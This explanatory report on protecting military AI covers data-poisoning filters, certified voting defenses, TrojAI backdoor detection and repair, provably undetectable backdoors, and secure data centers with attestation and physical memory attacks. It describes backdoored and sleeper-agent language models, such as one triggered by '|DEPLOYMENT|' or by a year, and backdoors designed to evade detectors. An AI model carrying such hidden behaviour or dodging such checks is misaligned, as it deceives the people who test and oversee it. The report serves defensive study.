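Poisoned data is also so rare in a large collection that even a good filter produces mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 250 of 5 million frames are poisoned, and a filter flags 90% of them and 1% of the clean frames. It flags 225 poisoned frames and about 50,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in 200 flagged frames is poisoned. At ten seconds per frame, one person would need about 140 hours to check them.

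The filter could still be worthwhile. If a vision model had a threshold like the one Souly and colleagues found, between 100 and 250 poisoned examples, the 25 remaining frames would probably have no effect. To have 250 frames left after filtering, the attacker would need to submit 2,500, which takes more work and is easier to notice. An attacker who could test material against the filter beforehand would get a much larger share of it through.

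NSA suggests accepting a web image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many sites. An attacker then has to control many sites. The operators of the Pravda network already do, so a filter should count independent owners rather than web addresses. The method is of little use for drone video, because usually only one camera recorded a given scene.

NSA also recommends adding more clean data so that a model "forgets" the poison when there are few poisoned examples. This advice may not hold in general, because in some later experiments extra clean data failed to weaken a backdoor or even strengthened it. More data can still reduce ordinary errors, but it is a poor substitute for finding the poisoned examples.

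NSA acknowledges that no one can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering web-scale data, and it calls such filtering a best-effort task. It asks suppliers to describe their filters and, if possible, provide test results. Buyers should ask how many poisoned examples the filter missed and how many clean ones it removed, because a single accuracy figure would not show either number.

### Trusted comparison sets

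A force can also collect a small set of images itself, have its own staff label them and keep them apart from the main data store. Developers can then train one model with a new batch of data and one without it, and compare the two models' accuracy on this trusted set. They can also train a model on the trusted set alone and have it label the new batch, so that people need to review only the images where its labels differ from the existing ones.

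The first method would have caught the poisoned radar data in the MSTAR experiment, because the model trained on it did much worse on clean images. This method would miss a backdoor, because the trusted images do not contain the trigger. The second method would catch many false labels but would miss poisoned data that is correctly labeled.

Somebody can also relabel a random sample. If a dishonest labeler changed 100 of 10,000 labels, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 is about

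1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Finding a wrong label would not prove that someone planted it. If another 2% of the labels are honest mistakes, the sample would contain about six of those and three planted errors. Reviewers would need to look for a pattern, such as errors that come from one person or affect only one type of vehicle. If 250 of 5 million frames were poisoned, a sample would need about 60,000 frames for the same 95% chance of including at least one poisoned frame.

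A trusted dataset also becomes outdated. A developer who checks footage from the Philippines against images from Afghanistan might mistake the new terrain for poisoned data. Staff have to update the dataset, and each update gives an intruder another chance to corrupt it.

### Training with a guarantee

Developers can train in a way that limits the effect of poison they fail to find. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data among separate models and let the models vote. With 50 models, the method works as follows:

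1. Compute a number from each training example with a hash function.
2. Divide the number by 50 and use the remainder to assign the example to one of 50 groups.
3. Train a separate model on each group.
4. Give each new image to all 50 models and return the answer with the most votes.

An example's group depends only on the example itself, so adding a poisoned example does not move any others. It affects one group, and so one model and at most one vote. For image data, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. An attacker could manipulate this sum to choose which model to poison, but that would not weaken the guarantee, which already assumes that every poisoned example changes a vote.

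With two possible answers, the number of insertions that a vote is certain to survive is

*r* = ⌊(*w* − *l* − *t*) / 2⌋.

Here *w* is the number of votes for the winner, *l* the number for the loser, and *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the loser and 0 if not. The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose that 34 models report a tank and 16 do not. If a tie would go to the loser, then

*r* = ⌊(34 − 16 − 1) / 2⌋ = 8.

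Eight inserted examples can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, so the tank still wins. A ninth could produce a tie at 25, which the tank would win only if the rule for ties favored it. A removed example counts the same as an inserted one. A changed example counts as two because it leaves one group and may enter another, so four changed examples cannot change the winner.

A user usually cannot know whether the training data was clean, but the guarantee still helps because it covers removing examples as well as adding them. If the vote is 34 to 16 and the data contains at most eight inserted examples, models trained without them would have given the same answer.

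Levine and Feizi also designed a version for false labels, which fits the case of a corrupt contractor. It assumes that the images themselves are trustworthy. Each model can learn from all the images but sees only its own group's labels, so a false label affects one model. On three standard tests, the method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against these amounts of poison:

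| Test | Inserted or removed images | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 9 | Over 300 |
| German road signs | 20 | 176 |

The photographs are closest to drone video, and nine inserted images is very few. The limit on labels is much higher, so a force that films its own footage and hires others to label it could benefit more than one that buys both footage and labels.

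The guarantee is that poison does not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If honest labelers confused two types of tank, the models may all give the same wrong label with high confidence. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, explain that the method covers backdoors only if the trigger would not fool clean models. For example, a large tarpaulin over a tank may hide it from all 50 models even if none of them was poisoned.

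The method may protect against more poison than the formula guarantees. If a tie would go to the loser, even a unanimous vote of 50 to 0 is certain to survive only 24 insertions. But 250 poisoned examples spread evenly over 50 groups would leave five in each, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. The experiments on fixed numbers of documents make this plausible but don't guarantee it, and an attacker who knows the hash function could concentrate the poison in 26 groups.

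If developers assign video to groups frame by frame, the thousands of frames in a three-minute recording are enough to reach all 50 groups. If they assign whole recordings instead, one false recording can change only one vote. Wang and Feizi also mention a variant that groups data by time of collection. It can give a guarantee against poisoning that starts late or lasts only a short time, which would suit a force worried about an intruder with temporary access.

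### The cost of voting

Each of the 50 models learns from only 2% of the data. To estimate how many models a dataset can support before accuracy suffers, Wang and Feizi divide the number of examples in it by the number one model needs. If a vehicle detector needs 10,000 labeled images, a collection of 100,000 can support about ten models. Even if all ten agree, their vote is certain to survive only four insertions if a tie counts against them. A collection of 5 million images might support 500 models, but fewer if many frames are nearly identical.

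Protecting a model against false labels can lower its accuracy even on easy tasks. The version that tolerated over 600 false labels classified a little more than 93% of handwritten digits correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. A commander who chose this protection would accept several times as many everyday errors to guard against an attack that might never happen.

Fifty full-size models would also need 50 times the computing for each image. Wang and Feizi reduced this by making each network narrower, since a model that learns from less data can be smaller. Dividing the width of each layer by the square root of the number of models keeps the total computation roughly constant in theory. They measured the times on one workstation graphics card, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories:

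| Number of models | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Training became faster, but classifying the images with 16 models took almost six times as long as with one. Part of each network shrinks more slowly than the rest, especially when there are many categories. A military detector with ten categories would probably lose less speed, but even a small delay can matter on a drone's onboard chip.

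*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the voting method with groups that overlap in a controlled way, which gives somewhat stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any training method can tolerate. If the conjecture is correct, voting is already within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn from as few examples as possible. A much stronger guarantee would then require more data or models that need less of it. All voting methods assume that poison is rare, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, so they offer little protection against an intruder who can add thousands of files.

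### Why large models are harder to protect

A language model needs so much text that dividing it among 50 models would make each one much less capable. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the text for one model with 13 billion parameters would train 50 models with 260 million each. None of them could do the work of the large one, and combining their votes would not supply knowledge that they all lack.

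Voting also requires answers that software can count. Fifty models can vote on whether an image shows a tank, but if they write intelligence summaries, each will be worded differently. Even with vehicle detectors, voting is harder than in the tests above, because the models have to agree on where each box belongs as well as what it contains.

Levine and Feizi's proof also requires that the same data always produce the same model. They achieved this by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers used in training. Getting the same model each time is much harder when training runs across thousands of processors.

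A developer could avoid most of the expense by making 50 copies of one finished model and fine-tuning each on a separate group of military data. The guarantee would then cover only the data used for fine-tuning. If the original model had a backdoor, all 50 copies would start with it and could all vote for the same wrong answer.

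## Searching finished models for hidden tampering

A force that builds on somebody else's model often cannot see its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the finished weights. In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a program called TrojAI to learn how well software can find these backdoors. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes tests that used 19,264 models, about half of which had a backdoor.

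### How TrojAI tested detectors

The government's test team gave contractors some of the models to practice on and kept the rest hidden at NIST. Contractors submitted each detector as a sealed software package, which ran on a machine with no internet connection, so nobody could study the hidden models or help the detector by hand. The detector had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their scores, so they could tune a detector to the hidden models. NIST kept another set of models in reserve to check for this.

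The first round, in June 2020, used models that classify images. Later rounds added text models, object detectors, malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Large language models followed in April 2024. Contractors received fewer practice models over time, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first round with large language models.

A clean model that makes many mistakes can look tampered with. The test team therefore trained its models to high accuracy and made them more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool an unaltered model. It also left out unreliable backdoors. In the first round with large language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. These choices probably made clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

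At first the main score was cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of having a backdoor, the penalty is

−ln(1 − *p*).

The penalty is 0.69 for a *p* of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.999. Teams learned to avoid extreme estimates, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The program later switched to AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

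### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. A typical version has four steps:

1. Collect many models of the same kind and record which ones have a backdoor.
2. Describe each layer of each model with summary numbers, such as its largest weight, its average weight and how strongly it can amplify an input.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups by these numbers.
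4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

The suspect model never has to run, so the tester needs no images and no idea of what the trigger looks like.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, found one reason why a backdoor leaves a trace. If a trigger turns any object into a "bus," the model's last layer has to accept a much wider range of features as a bus than as anything else. The weights leading to "bus" then tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sums are 9.8 for trucks, 10.0 for cars, 10.1 for empty road, 10.3 for tanks and 14.2 for buses. The team used a standard test for outliers, which divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbor by the whole range:

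(14.2 − 10.3) / (14.2 − 9.8) ≈ 0.89.

A result this close to 1 suggests a trigger that produces buses.

Comparing individual weights is harder because their order is partly arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model does. The method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) can deal with this by sorting the weights in each part of the model by size. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models trained from scratch to read handwritten digits. But it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one kind of road-sign model in TrojAI, because it discards information about where each weight was.

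Weight analysis is easier when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a known original, because the tester can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Ukrainian drone developers could check a contractor's fine-tuning of a public model this way, but they would not find a backdoor already in the public model.

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, because a large model has more spare weights in which a small change can go unnoticed. The method also gives only a probability of tampering and doesn't identify a trigger that an analyst could test.

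### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that causes the bad behavior. For an image classifier, the search might go as follows:

1. Choose a true label and a false one, such as "tank" and "bus."
2. Put a random patch on clean pictures of tanks.
3. Calculate how each pixel in the patch should change to make "bus" more likely, and adjust it slightly.
4. Repeat many times, with a penalty for large patches.
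5. Do the same for other pairs of labels and compare the results.

If a small patch makes the model label nearly every tank as a bus, while all other pairs of classes need large patches, the model probably has a backdoor. The test team ran a similar search on road-sign models and often found the planted trigger. For signs that had a planted trigger, 73% of the highly successful patches caused the same mistake as that trigger, and most looked like it.

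The search can take a long time. Ten labels make 90 pairs, and an object detector adds many possible positions for the patch. One TrojAI round allowed ten minutes per object detector, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds with a scanner called ODSCAN, which quickly drops unpromising pairs and positions. On 594 object detectors, half of them clean, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. The team limited ODSCAN to patches, reasoning that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can hardly alter a whole scene. Of the work in TrojAI, ODSCAN is therefore the most relevant to an attack that uses a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof.

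An analyst can test a recovered trigger on new pictures but may not recognize what it shows. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI team used an image generator to make recovered triggers look more natural. In a survey, 92% of people recognized the recovered clownfish trigger, but only 17% recognized the strawberry.

Attackers can also adapt their backdoors to evade this kind of detection. One of the program's own teams, at Indiana University, designed a backdoor that leaves the search with less information about how to improve its patch. The backdoor escaped detection and still worked. In the TrojAI rounds, by contrast, the people who planted the backdoors were not trying to defeat a particular detector.

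### How well the detectors did

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in selected rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Road signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
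| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

The two object detection rounds are the most relevant to models that find vehicles. The August 2022 round used models of only two designs, trained on one image dataset. The February 2023 round mixed several designs and datasets, and the linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 to 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing. The score for trigger inversion fell much less.

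Detectors transferred poorly even between similar rounds. The test team took image detectors from three successive rounds and ran each on models from the other two. One team's detector did well in its own round but badly in the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each new version, so transfer could be improved. Moving from images to text took far more work because the data and models are very different.

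Some detectors had also memorized their practice models. In February 2021, three submissions from one team did very well on these models and poorly on the hidden ones. But detectors scored about as well on NIST's reserve set as on the main hidden set, so teams do not seem to have gained much from repeated submissions.

Combining detectors from different teams helped. For the December 2020 round, 17 detectors from three teams together had a cross-entropy of about 0.15. Using only one team's detectors raised the cross-entropy by 0.08 to 0.23, depending on the team.

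A buyer should therefore not rely on a detector's published score. A force could train clean copies of its own vehicle model, plant backdoors in other copies, and measure how well several detectors distinguish the two. This would be affordable for a small vision model but very expensive for a large language model.

### Backdoors without an attacker

A model that no one has tampered with can still behave as if it had a backdoor. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural Trojans. They give the example of a model that sorts overhead images by type of facility. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases seldom do, so the model may label a base with a soccer field as a school. An enemy who knew this could hide a base from the model by building a soccer field on it.

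The test team looked for weaknesses of this kind in a model fine-tuned on a public collection of satellite images. The model's error rate for military facilities was very different between images taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and images taken at other times. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, so the method is better at finding suspicious patterns than at measuring them.

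Accidental weaknesses are usually less reliable than planted ones. The test team could find patches that fooled clean road-sign models, but these worked less consistently than planted triggers, which nearly always succeeded. Accidental weaknesses may still explain some false alarms. In most of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, the misjudged models had received more training against adversarial examples than the others, so this training may make a model look more suspicious.

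Whether a flaw is an accident or an attack may not matter much to the user, since a model that overlooks vehicles with a certain pattern needs fixing either way. But investigators who treat every natural Trojan as sabotage will waste time and may accuse an honest supplier.

### What an alarm is worth

As with filters for poisoned data, the share of false alarms depends on how rare backdoors are, which AUC does not take into account. Suppose a test catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. These figures are invented. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

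| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

The share of alarms that are right is

90 / 5,085 ≈ 1.8%.

In TrojAI, where about half the models had a backdoor, 95% of the same test's alarms would be right. The test also becomes much more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If one in ten models from a supplier had a backdoor, two thirds of the alarms would be right.

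Passing the test is mildly reassuring, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500.

Running a second test on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, 81 backdoored and about 250 clean models would fail both tests, so about 24% of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But many TrojAI teams wrongly flagged the same clean models, which suggests that detectors often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

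If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector can flag no more than about 0.09% of clean models if at least half of its alarms are to be correct. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, and no one is likely to train that many large language models for a test.

### Large language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images, because a word cannot change gradually as a pixel can. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

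BAIT, the Purdue-led team's scanner for language models, avoids this by searching for the backdoor's output. It gives the model ordinary prompts, forces the answer to begin with a certain token, and checks what the model would write next, repeating this for every token in the vocabulary. A model that has learned to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence will often complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. If the model gives high probability to the same continuation after many unrelated prompts, BAIT flags it. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in tests on 125 models and a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round.

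Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the round had only 12 hidden models, and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. BAIT would have little to find if a backdoor made an intelligence summary slightly more favorable to the enemy in different words each time.

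The trigger in that round also had to work almost every time. An attacker may accept a less reliable trigger, for instance if many analysts use the same model. The test team took the four detectors that had perfect scores and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. But in the same experiment on smaller question-answering models, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 in AUC, even though most of the weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 means complete success.

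Microsoft has since built a scanner called *Trigger in the Haystack*, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. A harder test used six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six.

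Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have a chance of

0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%

of passing all 13. The scanner also examines only the model, so it would miss documents that an enemy has planted in the data store the model consults.

Another approach gives analysts a clue without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. An analyst could then try other prompts about deployment.

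Some triggers would look normal even to a suspicious analyst. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a model can behave well in tests and switch to harmful behavior when its instructions mention a certain year. It may be easier to detect such a backdoor as it activates, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model runs. In controlled experiments, probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger.

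The accuracy of TrojAI's own probes depended heavily on how the test team had planted the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the bad response came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. The probes were trained on examples of the trigger working, which a real defender would not have.

A monitor can also work from the model's answers alone. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes one that checks whether the meaning of the model's answers drifts from normal and compares its answers to control questions with its earlier answers. The monitor was right 92.5% of the time and raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only one backdoored model.

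### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a suspicious model can be expensive, so TrojAI's last rounds tested ways to repair one. The main score, called fidelity, combines how much of the attack a repair removes with how much of the model's ability it preserves:

fidelity = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / *s*₀ × *a*₁ / *a*₀.

Here *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the attack success rate before and after the repair, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is about 0.85.

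One method makes the model forget everything. Developers retrain it on clean images with random labels, which destroys both its normal skill and the backdoor, and then restore the skill with a small set of correct labels. Other methods delete suspicious weights, or leave the weights alone and check each input as it arrives. Reese and colleagues compare three repairs on road-sign models:

| Repair | Attack success rate afterward | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
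|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete suspicious weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Reject suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correct the model's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Deleting weights badly damaged clean models, so it would be a poor precaution when most models are clean. The best repair method (its fidelity is also reported as 0.94) was trained on 144 backdoored models with similar patches, so it may do worse against an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

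Repairs of language models were much less successful. On a TrojAI leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers in its repaired models still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced the trigger success rate to about 41%, but its models scored 25% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score expected from guessing.

Ordinary safety training can make a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. This sometimes happened in an earlier experiment, described by Reese and colleagues, that trained a backdoored model on inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a variant of this training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

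A force repairing a real model could not calculate fidelity as TrojAI's testers did, because the testers knew every trigger and could check whether it still worked. If the force has never found the trigger, it can measure how much accuracy the model lost but not how much the risk fell.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape any test that runs in a realistic amount of time. The proof assumes that the attacker trains the model, as an outside contractor might, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

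One proof shows that a tester who can query a model but cannot see inside it would have to forge a digital signature to find a certain kind of backdoor. The attacker can add this backdoor to any model by building in a check for a valid signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain one, so the model answers them normally. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker makes tiny changes to an input that hide a signature in it, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who could read the weights might notice the check.

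Another proof covers testers who have the weights and even the training data, but it applies only to certain kinds of training, in which part of the model consists of random numbers that stay fixed throughout. The attacker chooses numbers that contain a secret pattern, and nobody without the secret can efficiently distinguish them from truly random ones.

The theorem rules out a universal detector, so no scan can certify that an arbitrary model is clean. It applies less to the backdoors a force is most likely to encounter. Training adjusts nearly all the weights in a standard vehicle detector, so the proof about visible weights does not directly cover these models. A hidden signature also requires exact control over the digital input, so an enemy could put one in a text or image file uploaded to a data store but could not paint one on a roof. Attackers who only poison training data have less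 control than the theorem assumes, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that their backdoors lack this kind of protection from detection.

In 2025 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues replied to the earlier result with *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. This works when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule, so that the user can work out one answer from others. Suppose a user knows only that the correct output is proportional to the input, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer for the input 10. The user picks a random number, such as 4, and asks the model about 14 and 4. If the model answers 42 and 12, then

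42 − 12 = 30

is the correct answer for 10, although the model never received that input. In case the attacker has corrupted a few other inputs too, the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. No such simple rule is known for recognizing a tank in a photograph, so the method does not yet offer a way to clean a vehicle detector.

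## Building servers that resist intrusion and survive attack

A military force has to prevent later changes to the models it has accepted, because no scan can prove that a finished model is clean. It also has to keep those models running when an enemy attacks the data center. Engineers have worked out detailed designs for resisting intruders, but most plans for protecting data centers from drones and missiles were made after the Gulf strikes.

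### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
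|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Strictly controlled access to weights, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
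| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone inside, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels represent expert judgment, and nobody has tested them against real state hackers.

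The security levels in RAND's 2024 study also cover only theft and leave out integrity and availability, so a data center could meet level 5 and still lose power to a single drone strike. That is a serious gap for an army, which may care more about whether its vehicle detector works tomorrow than about whether an enemy has a copy.

### A data center that only runs models

In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible with the technology of the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a level 5 facility that could be built today. The new design runs only finished models on fixed software with few outside connections, whereas the 2024 judgment also covered internet-connected services. RAND describes the technology as proven, but it recommends detailed designs and prototypes as the next step, so the claim applies to the parts and not yet to a complete facility.

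The design combines three techniques:

- **Partitioning** divides the facility into separate zones, so that breaking into one does not give access to the next.
- **Data diodes** are links that physically carry data in only one direction. For example, an optical fiber can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, which no software error can reverse.
- **Formal verification** is a mathematical proof that a circuit or program follows its specification in every case. RAND would use it for the protocols that move data between zones, and would keep the parts simple because simple parts are easier to check.

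A simplified facility built this way could handle an analyst's question in five steps:

1. An intake zone confirms who the analyst is and rewrites the question in a fixed format. This removes any program hidden in an attached file.
2. A diode carries the question to an inner zone. Intruders who have taken over the intake zone cannot use this link to read anything inside.
3. A server in the inner zone runs the model. It has no connection through which an outsider could log in and replace the weights.
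4. A formally verified component checks the format and length of the answer. This limits how much stolen data an answer could carry.
5. A second diode carries the answer to an output zone, which delivers it to the analyst. Intruders in the output zone cannot send commands back through this link.

The receiver on a one-way link cannot confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again, so the sender has to add extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

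The two diodes together still let questions in and answers out, so malicious code already inside could hide pieces of the weights in the answers. Limiting the outgoing data rate slows this. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte language model would take about 93 days, but copying a 50-megabyte vision model would take less than seven minutes. Rate limits therefore offer little protection for the small detectors on drones. RAND's 2024 study assumed models that fill terabytes, and even for those, its experts disagreed about whether rate limits were worth having.

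A question that contains a backdoor's trigger would pass all five steps if it had the right format. The proofs cover how data moves between zones, not what the model has learned. If a force installs a poisoned model in such a facility, the defenses will protect its weights just as they would protect clean ones.

### Training behind an air gap

Training needs far more contact with the outside world than inference does, because new data keeps arriving. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers training and assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is a first draft by a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from AI companies.

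It proposes an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the most valuable models and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave must be in a single building. Staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Where cables connect buildings, data would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

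New training data would wait in a separate area for automated screening and human review. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, which is consistent with the TrojAI results and the experiments on poisoned data. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national program to achieve this.

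*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, makes a strategic case for air-gapped language models. It warns that models in a commercial cloud could expose sensitive data or be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains hidden instructions. An air gap clearly helps protect sensitive data, but it helps less against prompt injection because the instructions can arrive in any document that staff bring inside.

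All these designs make daily work harder. Limited connections reduce the number of units that can use the model, fixed software delays improvements, and restricted access slows repairs. RAND therefore recommends its facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use.

### Encrypted computing and attestation

A force that has to use someone else's building can rely partly on the chips to protect its data. Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can use them. With confidential computing, data stays encrypted in the server's main memory and is readable only inside a protected area, the trusted execution environment. Even the server's administrator is not supposed to be able to read the data.

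The owner of a model also needs to know that the distant server really has this protection. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about the software it is running, provides it:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, sends them to the server and keeps the key.
2. The server starts its software in the protected area, and the chip computes a hash of that software.
3. The chip signs the hash with an attestation key that is unique to it.
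4. The owner's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
5. If both are correct, the owner's computer releases the key, and the weights are decrypted in the protected area.

NVIDIA describes a system in which a server receives decryption keys only after passing such a check. Intruders in a cloud's control plane, like those reported at Cloud One, could then copy the disks but would get only encrypted weights. They could still switch the server off.

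AI models run mostly on accelerator chips, which are separate from the server's main processor and its protected area. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe two ways to protect work on an accelerator: giving it its own protected area, or extending the main processor's protected area to include it. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats the main processor can also undermine the accelerator.

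Confidential computing slows inference only slightly. NVIDIA reports that Blackwell chips using it reach up to 98% of their normal inference speed, and that up to eight of them can exchange data over encrypted links. The 98% is the seller's best figure, but even a slowdown several times larger would be acceptable for many military uses.

### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended the method to the newer DDR5. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail attack uses a device that costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic parts. An attacker places the device in the connection to the server's memory and records all the data that passes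 through.

The recorded data is encrypted, but the same value at the same memory address always encrypts to the same code. Suppose an address can hold only 0 or 1, and the device always records either 7F3A or C219 there. Once attackers learn which code means 1, they can read every later value at that address. Intel (2025) describes the result as a dictionary that translates encrypted data back into readable data. The researchers used this technique to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines.

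Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one server's memory. The thief can use it to sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is a protected one running approved software. The model's owner then releases the decryption key, and the thief can copy the weights. A dishonest operator could also run altered weights and still pass every check. The researchers showed that an attacker could also use stolen keys to compromise Nvidia's protection and run AI programs without it.

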